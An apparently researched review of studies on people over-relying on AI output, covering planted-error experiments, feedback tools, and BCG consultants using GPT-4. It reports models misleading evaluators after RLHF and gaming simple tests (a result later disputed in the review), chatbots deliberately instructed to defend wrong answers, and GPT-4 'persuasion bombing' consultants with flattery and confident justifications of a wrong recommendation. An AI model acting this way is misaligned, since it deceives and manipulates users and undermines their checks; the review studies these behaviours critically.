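The students drew 68 mascots after prompting with sketches, 55 after prompting with text and 54 after using sketches with tags. The researchers' statistical model gave a 74% probability that sketching increased the number of ideas compared with text, so the difference could well be due to chance. Variety and quality did not clearly differ. Adding tags appeared to reduce originality slightly, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students found it harder to express their intentions through sketches alone, enjoyed it less, and preferred text.

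The experiment does not establish whether sketching prevents fixation. Every student worked with AI, so there is no baseline for how many ideas they would have had unaided. The researchers also built a rough, hand-drawn style into the two sketching conditions but not the text condition, so any benefit could come from drawing the prompt or from seeing a less finished picture.

Another possible remedy is to have a model suggest other ways to see the problem. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) tested this with tools for designers, including one that generated alternative descriptions of a problem on demand, and found no evidence that LLMs helped with reframing. The workshop group, by contrast, changed the question after seeing what its own proposals would look like together. Seeing a concrete consequence they dislike may give people a stronger reason to rethink a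 problem than reading alternative descriptions of it, though no study here compares the two directly.

Designers of new tools are also trying to delay the first image. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) presents a system in which users explore conceptual directions in a separate stage before generating an image. Subramonyam and colleagues similarly advise exploring before committing. But the museum workshops suggest that counting ideas is not enough to detect fixation. A group can come up with many shapes and locations for a sign while thinking less and less about what the sign is for.

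### Why people give a model poor feedback

Someone who sees what is wrong with a draft still has to explain it to the model. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about chatbot conversations that had gone badly. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work at technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler tasks.

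The researchers coded each sentence of the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which say that a speaker should be relevant, truthful and clear, and should give the right amount of information. They identified four barriers to good feedback, each with a contribution from both sides:

| Barrier | The model's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Gives up or starts a new chat |
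| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Can't put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes unrequested changes | Writes little more than "try again" |

A vague comment can lead to a poor revision, which gives the user less reason to write a careful comment next time. One participant said that if a kind of task usually took seven prompts, it probably wasn't worth trying. Four of the five less experienced participants had not realized they could give the model feedback. Several people knew what they wanted but not how to phrase it. This communication barrier resembles the gulf of envisioning, except that it remains after the user has seen a draft.

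For a second study, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and attach a comment, undo a change, compare versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The texts were pitches, proposals and applications that drew on the writers' own experience, so the model needed information only they could supply.

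| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

Feedback became more specific and referred to the goal more often. The difference in clarity could easily be due to chance, and participants were about equally satisfied with the two texts. The increase in length may be partly due to the interface, which added the highlighted passage to each comment before sending it to the model. Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them.

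Giving better feedback on a text is also different from checking it better. The researchers found verifiability problems, such as claims without evidence, in about half of the model's replies in both conditions. They measured how well people explained the changes they wanted, but not whether people noticed unsupported claims. With FeedbackGPT, the food bank's coordinator could have highlighted her second paragraph, asked for a warmer tone only there, and scored well for specific feedback while leaving in the 40% figure.

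### A system that leads the writer through planning

Several of Sharma and colleagues' participants wanted the model to take more initiative. For *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, drawing on Flower and Hayes's model of writing and later research into how teams write together.

CoWriter's main agent leads the writer through defining a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting, revising, copyediting and a final review. At each step it asks questions or offers choices, and the writer can skip ahead or go back. A second component tracks progress and reminds the main agent of unanswered questions. A third reviews the draft. It sees the stated goal but not the conversation, so the discussion that produced a passage can't influence the review.

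Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, combining their own experience with evidence from ten academic papers. They wrote one with CoWriter, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other with the same model in an ordinary chat window beside a shared document. Each session could last up to 75 minutes.

Eleven of the 14 said they would prefer CoWriter for future writing, and one preferred the ordinary chat. The split was the same for which post they would be more willing to publish under their own name. CoWriter sessions were slightly shorter on average (62 minutes compared with 68), and more students found them less mentally demanding. Outside readers tended to find the posts written with CoWriter more interesting and more natural, with more storytelling and personal experience.

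CoWriter invited the user to contribute more than twice as often per 100 words as the ordinary chat did, which mainly confirms that it followed its instructions. The users' responses are more informative, because they could have ignored the extra invitations. They responded directly to 57% of CoWriter's invitations and 47% of the ordinary chat's, taking up 235 and 109 in total.

The study changed many things at once, so its results can't separate the effects of the planning steps, the questions and the outside reviewer. The students were writing personal blog posts, so they had plenty to contribute, and Amar and colleagues acknowledge that expert and creative writers may want less guidance.

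The results for ownership are also stronger than those for accuracy. Students found posts written with CoWriter easier to verify, and its citations pointed to short passages instead of very long stretches of a paper. But both systems scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of citation quality, and the researchers did not test whether students caught errors. A writer who feels that a text is her own might check it more carefully before publishing, or she might trust it more because she helped plan it.

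### When the exchange prompts reflection and when it replaces it

The exchange seems most likely to make people reflect when they bring something of their own to compare with the reply. Xiao had a line to defend or change, and the workshop group had proposals whose consequences it could recognize. When people have no such starting point, it is easier for them to adopt the model's interpretation. Xiao cites a study of tarot reading with AI in which instant answers tended to cut short people's own intuitive interpretations. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment, who more often took neither side, may also have lacked a starting point.

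When a model replies with a description of what a change does, or a question about the writer's purpose, it leaves the next decision to the person. A set of options does too, but the options all come from the same model. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) points out that a generator interprets a designer's intentions, while clay or paper only resists them, and that the generator's default choices can narrow what designers imagine. Designers have to learn to recognize those defaults. Someone choosing the best of three similar pictures may be exercising judgement without noticing how limited the choice is.

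People also need the time and energy for another round. Marble's users had to wait for a new scene and explore it before they could learn anything from a revision, and several of Sharma and colleagues' participants accepted a mediocre reply and fixed it themselves because that was faster. Fixing a text by hand can involve plenty of thought, but a person who accepts a draft because correcting it is too tiring in effect leaves the remaining decisions to the model.

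Finally, people need a way to remember what the draft leaves out. Participants in one museum group went back to the worksheet they had filled in before seeing any pictures. It reminded them to consider how the signs would work in a power failure, and they included emergency power in their final presentation. A note beside the coordinator's draft saying "480 households, then 600" could have served the same purpose.

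## Experiments with planted errors

An experimenter could measure how often people miss an error like the coordinator's 40% by giving the same letter to a hundred people and counting how many send it unchanged. This rate can't be determined from a log. A good design includes a comparison group who work without a model, because some people would make the same mistake on their own. The material also has to include correct items, because a participant who rejects everything catches every error. The errors are hard to choose because an absurd one can make participants distrust the rest of the text, while one that nobody could detect shows only how much of the text they used.

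### Three tasks with a chatbot that defended its mistakes

Liu and colleagues recruited 77 participants, average age 22, from two universities. Participants worked online in their own browsers, with the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. They did the survival ranking twice, once with the chatbot and once without. One ranking was for a crash on the moon and the other was for a crash in the desert.

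The rankings came from training exercises with answers agreed by experts. In the moon exercise, experts ranked a box of matches last of 15 items. The chatbot's list put it third, with the explanation that matches were crucial because oxygen was limited, and moved the oxygen tanks from first place to eighth. The researchers left a few items at or near their correct positions so that participants wouldn't immediately see that the list was wrong.

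The chatbot's summary of an article about sneezing contained eleven planted errors. One was the claim that a sneeze flushes out cells, where the article had particulates. The twenty errors about the Copenhagen trip included wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. Participants could search the web for the trip but not for the article.

For these two tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work. A summary with four of the eleven errors would score 4/11, or 36%. Because the denominator includes errors that participants may never have seen, the score can be lower than the share of the errors they saw that they accepted. The chatbot gave its false travel information when participants asked about the relevant topics, so someone who asked about three attractions could get a better score than someone who asked about ten and checked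 most of them.

The ranking had a different score. The researchers measured how many places, on average, a participant's ranking was from the experts', then subtracted the result without the chatbot from the result with it. Finally, they rescaled these differences so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest became 1:

score = (participant's difference − lowest difference) ÷ (highest difference − lowest difference).

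Suppose a participant is 3 places off alone and 5 places off with the chatbot, a difference of 2. If the differences in the group run from −1 to 4, her score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score measures how much worse she did with the chatbot, relative to the other participants, so 0.6 doesn't mean that she accepted 60% of the errors. Someone who performed the same with and without the chatbot would score 0.2.

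On average, using the chatbot left participants' rankings significantly further from the experts' in both the moon and desert versions. But none of the three scores counts the correct information that participants rejected, so the experiment cannot measure under-reliance.

### What people did while they kept the errors

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a person's behavior during a task could reveal over-reliance before the finished work did. They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group windows with similar sequences of actions. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed the researchers' consistency tests. In 18 of those, over-reliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data.

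The researchers then examined typical sequences from these groups and identified five patterns:

| Behavior | Task | Participants with high over-reliance | Participants with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page before relying on the chatbot |
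| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Looked back at its list for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Finding a place to edit | Article | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted a long passage | Went to particular words and changed them |
| Pausing before a question | Ranking | Stopped for a while, then typed and reworded a message to the chatbot | Pattern absent |

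Participants' accounts support some of these descriptions. One person with low over-reliance reported having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot. Others wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few sentences from the chatbot. A participant with high over-reliance gave the chatbot the whole article, checked the result roughly and found it "basically consistent with the article."

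Pasting is linked to over-reliance partly because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes every error in it. Someone in a hurry could do the same without trusting the chatbot at all. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of windows suggests, because neighboring 60-second windows share 59 seconds of activity and all the windows from one person's task have the same over-reliance score.

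Each pattern is based on a small and sometimes uncertain number of participants. The researchers' summary table lists 32 participants for the copying pattern, while their text lists 36. They acknowledge that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. A tool that warned everyone who pasted often would therefore be premature, although the patterns suggest what its designers might test.

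### Questioning the chatbot and believing it anyway

The most surprising pattern is the pause before a question, because it looks like the start of a check, yet the participants who showed it had high over-reliance scores. Nine participants did this in the ranking task. They stopped on the task page, went to the chatbot and wrote a follow-up, often deleting and retyping parts of it. Their questions included "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" The second contains the fact that makes matches useless there. One participant reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me."

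Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on a doubt. In their terms, participants *monitored* their thinking well enough to sense a problem but did not *control* it by looking for evidence elsewhere. That seems too harsh on these nine people, because the survival exercise was supposed to rely on common sense, without outside information. They had only their own knowledge and a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and their mistake was to trust its explanation over what they already knew.

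Other participants asked questions and did well. One with low over-reliance asked what conditions were like on the moon and how each item could be used, then worked out the ranking from the answers. These questions gave the participant facts to reason from, whereas asking the model to justify its ranking is more likely to produce an argument for that ranking. The distinction seems useful, but it rests on a few people's accounts.

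Liu and colleagues instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so the experiment is evidence of what can happen when a model persists in a mistake, but it doesn't estimate how often questioning a model fails in everyday use. They defend this design by pointing out that models do sometimes persist in mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who didn't take the tasks seriously, and set the difficulty so that people would need help to finish in time. These conditions gave people who might have ignored the chatbot at home good reasons to use it. Nine people showed the pattern in the 62 usable recordings of the ranking task, so its frequency could easily be very different in another group.

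### How often people follow a wrong answer they could have worked out

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on what people do when they are free to ignore the model. Participants answered seven short puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

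Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o while solving the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants were free to enter any final answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on a little over half the puzzles. They then followed 92.7% of its correct answers (under-reliance of about 7%) and 79.8% of its wrong ones (over-reliance of about 80%). They rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but not much.

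People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, whether or not they consulted it. A wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 80% might suggest, because people working alone already got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who followed the assistant would have given the same wrong answer without it. They would not count as over-reliant under the stricter definition, which includes only people who switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

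Shaw and Nave call the behavior *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people keep reasoning and use a tool for part of the work. They propose that AI has become a "System 3" alongside fast and slow thinking. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which presents the research to managers, says they believe System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

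Seven puzzles cannot establish such a broad claim, and the follow rates don't measure how much people thought. A participant might think of "10 cents," check with the assistant and get the same wrong answer. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system can be sensible when it is usually right. The evidence strongly supports the finding that people often follow wrong answers, but the claim that they stop thinking is an interpretation.

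People with the assistant also reported higher overall confidence, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall with the number of wrong answers they received. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, average confidence was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong.

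### Longer explanations raise confidence

To find out what persuades people, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept answers the same and changed the explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, they showed 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. The errors were real mistakes by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, not planted ones. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

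In the second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure."

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

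With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 0.6. The models' internal confidence was better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about which answers were doubtful that readers couldn't get from the text. Participants did become less confident when the model used a phrase such as "I am not sure".

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. The models were right on about half of the questions overall and on 39% of those where participants chose a different answer. Together, these figures can be used to estimate over-reliance and under-reliance.

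Of 1,000 answers, about 500 were right and 500 wrong. Participants changed 180, including about 70 of the right answers (14%) and 110 of the wrong ones, so they accepted about 390 wrong answers (78%). Even as rough estimates, these figures indicate that participants were very poor at detecting errors.

Rejecting an answer also did these participants little good. Only 33% of their replacements were correct, compared with 39% of the model's answers to the same questions. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so they often could not correct an answer they doubted.

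### Deadlines, rewards and trust

Time pressure might make people more likely to accept errors, and Liu and colleagues suggest it may have affected their participants. Shaw and Nave tested this by giving 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and another 257 as long as they liked. Accuracy without the assistant was lower with the time limit (32.6%) than without it (46.9%). But people followed the assistant's wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed fewer of its right answers under the limit, 67.4% instead of 80.3%, though the difference between this drop and the smaller one for wrong answers could be due to chance.

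The deadline thus made people worse at solving puzzles but not noticeably more willing to accept wrong advice. This may not hold for longer work, because thirty seconds is enough to read a one-line answer, while someone with ten minutes to read a four-page report may have to skip whole sections.

In the third experiment, 238 people received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Another 212 received neither the rewards nor the feedback. The first group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the second. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

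This fits the idea that people check more when more is at stake, but it doesn't prove that the money made the difference, because the same participants also got immediate feedback from which they could learn that the assistant was often wrong. Nobody told the coordinator that her last letter contained a false number. Even with the money and the feedback, participants followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

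In the first experiment, someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer as someone with average trust. People who did better on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. In the second experiment, trust again predicted how often people followed the assistant, but the reasoning test did not. Participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may have influenced the ratings.

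### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching people how a system works makes them more careful. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab brought up five possible continuations written by a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers had a model put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of the five.

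Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions. Faulty suggestions made up 22.6% of those the second group accepted, compared with 14.6% in the first group. The researchers had expected the second group to accept fewer faulty ones. Grammarly, a writing checker, also flagged more problems in the second group's finished letters.

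The researchers suggest that overtrust may explain the difference. People who had heard how the assistant worked may have seen it as more competent, and they did rate it as easier to use. Most participants in both groups noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so the difference wasn't simply due to one group missing them.

The evidence for this backfire is fragile. The gap between 22.6% and 14.6% was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The number of faulty suggestions accepted per word did differ significantly, at about three in a 300-word letter compared with two. But the researchers analyzed both measures as exploratory and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group with the short video and 42% of the other. When the researchers adjusted for native language, neither difference was significant.

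The pilot study is another reason for caution because its result went the other way. Among its eight participants, faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one. Together, these results give little reason to think that a technical explanation makes people better at catching errors, but they don't establish that it makes them worse.

Both groups also did better than chance. Two of every five suggestions were faulty, so if participants had chosen at random, 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have had faults. Participants could also correct a suggestion after accepting it, and some said they had. Grammar mistakes are relatively easy to catch because a fluent reader can often see them without looking anything up, but the coordinator's sentence about a 40% rise had no grammar mistake to notice.

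### Training models on people's approval

If people approve some wrong answers, a model trained to win their approval might learn to produce more of them. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The method works as intended only if approval is a good guide to quality.

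In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators read a question about a passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument or search for the relevant lines.

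Evaluators approved the models' answers more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

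In a second task, ten students judged computer programs and could run their own tests. Their approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The students typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

The finding became a well-known warning about RLHF, but it is now in doubt. In a December 2025 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

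The critics tried to replicate only one setting, and they describe their evidence as "not comprehensive" in the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong. They also distinguish training on paid annotators' ratings, which they consider standard, from training on user feedback. Their objections concern how the models came to produce misleading arguments, so it remains uncertain whether ordinary training has this effect. The evaluators' responses are still evidence of how people judge model outputs. Given three minutes and a persuasive argument, they approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

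### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These are the rates at which people accepted wrong items and rejected right ones:

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong items accepted | Right items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | First experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| | Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| | Second, 30 seconds | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| | Third, no reward or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
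| | Third, reward and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam questions | All explanations | about 78% (estimate) | about 14% (estimate) |
| Wen and colleagues, reading questions | Before training | 41.0% and 46.7% | not given |
| | After training | 65.1% and 70.2% | not given |
| Rismani and colleagues, cover letters | Short video | about 5% (estimate) | not comparable |
| | Long video | about 8% (estimate) | not comparable |
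| Liu and colleagues, three tasks | All participants | no average given | not measured |

The figures for the cover letters come from the same data as the 14.6% and 22.6% above, but they are much lower because they measure something different. The earlier percentages are the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, while over-reliance is the share of faulty suggestions that were accepted. People with the short video accepted a suggestion in about 65% of their requests. In 100 requests, they would see about 200 faulty suggestions and accept 9 or 10 of them, which is about 5%. They could choose only one of the five suggestions per request, so they had to leave most of the sound ones even if they trusted them.

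On the puzzles, participants followed the assistant's wrong advice in 79.8% of the cases in which they consulted it. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles on which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Unlike the 79.8%, this lower rate also reflects participants' decisions about whether to ask.

The errors differ even more. Shaw and Nave used mistakes that people tend to make without help, Rismani and colleagues used mistakes that many readers can see at a glance, and Wen and colleagues used questions about passages that nobody had time to read. An average across these studies would mostly reflect which kinds of error the researchers chose and how many participants they recruited, so it would not predict how many people would miss a wrong percentage in a funding letter.

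The models were also wrong far more often than a user would expect of a current model on similar questions. About half of the answers to the puzzles and exam questions were wrong. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so someone who sees one error in fifty answers may check less. But people doing their own work can choose familiar subjects, take more time and consult other sources, which could help them catch more errors.

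Comparisons within an experiment avoid most of these problems because the task, the errors and the counting method stay the same. Reward and feedback together lowered acceptance of wrong puzzle answers by about 22 percentage points, while the 30-second limit barely changed it. Researchers can test whether those differences also appear with letters and reports, even though the starting acceptance rates will differ.

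## Consultants at work: iteration, accuracy and challenging the model

Most planted-error experiments used puzzles and exam questions that had little to do with the participants' jobs. Professionals might catch more mistakes in work they know well. In 2023, researchers tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Two later analyses examined how some of these consultants worked with the model and what happened when they challenged it.

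### A business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, describes the experiment. Its title refers to the uneven abilities of language models, which may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. After each consultant did a task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Both GPT-4 groups used the version available in April 2023.

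About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Graders gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 when consultants had no AI, 5.7 when they had GPT-4, and 5.9 when they had GPT-4 and training. The consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster.

The other 373 consultants had up to an hour to write a note to the head of a fictional clothing company, recommending which of its three brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people at the company. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. Without planting any errors, the researchers had adjusted the case in trial runs so that GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand even when it had all the material.

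| Group | Recommended the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the note, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, about 65% of consultants in the two groups with AI got the case right, compared with 84.5% in the group without it, a drop of 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports this as "19% less likely," but the relative drop is about 23%. Roughly 15 in 100 consultants got the case wrong without AI and 35 in 100 with it, so on balance AI accounted for more than half of the errors in the AI groups.

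Consultants who had prompt training did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the training, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The training slightly improved their work on the shoe task, but there was no sign that it helped them notice that the model was wrong.

The graders who rated coherence did not know which brand was right. They gave higher ratings to notes written with AI, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The researchers estimated that a note with the wrong recommendation written with AI would score about 7 out of 10, compared with 6 for one with the right recommendation written without it, so a chief executive who chose between the two by how well they were argued would tend to pick the wrong one.

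The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and their performance could affect their bonuses and promotions at BCG. Those with AI finished sooner on average. They may have spent less time on the interviews, which contained the decisive details, but the average times aren't enough to confirm this.

The 19-point drop comes from a single case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it, so it doesn't predict how much AI would harm consulting work in general. A current model might find the details in the interviews, but help from newer models doesn't always improve the result. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of work. The unaided worker ranked above every assisted one on three tasks, and only one model's guidance was better on average than no guidance. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the work alone was not the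 best assistant.

### Three ways of working with the same model

The first follow-up analysis divided 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case into three groups, based on records of their conversations and on interviews. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, gives the researchers' names for the groups and their sizes, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) kept up a dialogue with the model throughout the work. They broke the problem into parts, asked the model to check its answers, and argued with it.
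- "Centaurs" (14%) used the model for narrow tasks, such as explaining a method or polishing text they had written.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over the whole problem, usually in one or two prompts.

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives an example of narrow use in which a consultant asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, took the formula from the reply, and did the calculation in Excel. Among the consultants who handed over the whole problem, 44% submitted the model's output unchanged (about 29 people, or 12% of the 244), and the rest made only superficial edits.

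The narrow users were the most accurate. They and the consultants who worked in continuous dialogue wrote about equally persuasive notes, while those who handed over the problem wrote less persuasive ones. In the Claude conversations that Anthropic studied, users who iterated also questioned the model more. Here, the consultants in continuous dialogue did the most of both, but they were not the most likely to be right.

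The ranking doesn't show how large the gap was, but the main experiment's results limit it. The number 244 is the total of the two groups with AI, which had 125 and 119 members. About 159 of them, or 65%, recommended the right brand. The 34 or so narrow users were the most accurate group, so their accuracy was somewhere between just above 65% and 100%. If all of them were right, the other 210 consultants were right about 60% of the time. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, which is within the narrow users' possible range. Using the model narrowly may therefore have been better than relying on it heavily but no better than not using it.

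The consultants also chose their own styles and "naturally sorted themselves" into the three groups, according to *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). More capable consultants may have preferred to do the analysis themselves. Consultants who had solved the first case without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, so ability did matter. Someone who had already spotted the details in the interviews would also have had less to ask the model, so narrow use could be a result of getting the answer right as well as a cause of it.

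Prompt training could also be part of the explanation. Candelon and colleagues say that participants were not given different instructions about how to work with the AI. But if the 244 participants are the two AI groups from the main experiment, about half had the training, and they were right less often than the other half. If the training encouraged people to hold long dialogues or hand over more of the work, it would account for some of the difference between the styles. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning participants to styles.

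Walsh reports that the styles also differed in what people learned. Narrow users learned more about business analysis by asking about methods, consultants in continuous dialogue learned more about working with AI, and those who handed over the problem learned neither. The case took an hour at most, so this is weak evidence of lasting skills, but it makes sense that someone who gets a formula and does the calculation learns more than someone who gets only the result.

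### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

Some of the consultants in continuous dialogue asked the model to check its own work, as guides to using AI often recommend. According to Candelon and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer by justifying it confidently. The second follow-up analysis looks more closely at such exchanges, covering 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output within the conversation by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing with its conclusions.

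Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes three stages in the model's replies and quotes fragments of them. When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify the brand it had recommended, it replied with more statistics supporting that brand. When the consultant objected, it apologized, praised the objection ("You are correct in your assessment") and promised to be thorough, but kept the same recommendation. If the consultant continued, it combined further calculations with assurances about its reliability and talk of what "we" could achieve together. One reply suggested that the problem was the consultant's failure to provide any financial data.

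The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and sort the model's tactics into Aristotle's appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could lead users to override their expert judgement.

The second stage is the easiest to misread, because a reply that agrees with the user sounds like a correction, and a user who goes by the tone may think the check has worked. The food bank's coordinator could ask about her 40%, read "Great catch, thank you for flagging this," and find the same figure in the next version with a longer explanation.

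### Does a challenge make the model argue harder?

Walsh reports that the harder the consultants pushed, the more intensely the model defended its answer. This may be true of GPT-4, but the study is weaker evidence for it than the striking name suggests.

The number of challenges was probably small. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts from the 72 consultants. That would be 60 prompts each, or one every 30 seconds, in a task that consultants with AI finished in about half an hour. The total more likely covers all 244 consultants, at about 18 prompts each. Candelon and colleagues mention nearly 5,000 interactions for that larger group, and *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 as the number of consultants in the persuasion study. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts at validation, fewer than two for each of the 72. The company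 sells training in checking AI output, so its count needs confirmation, but it is a more plausible measure of the researchers' evidence about challenges than the prompt total.

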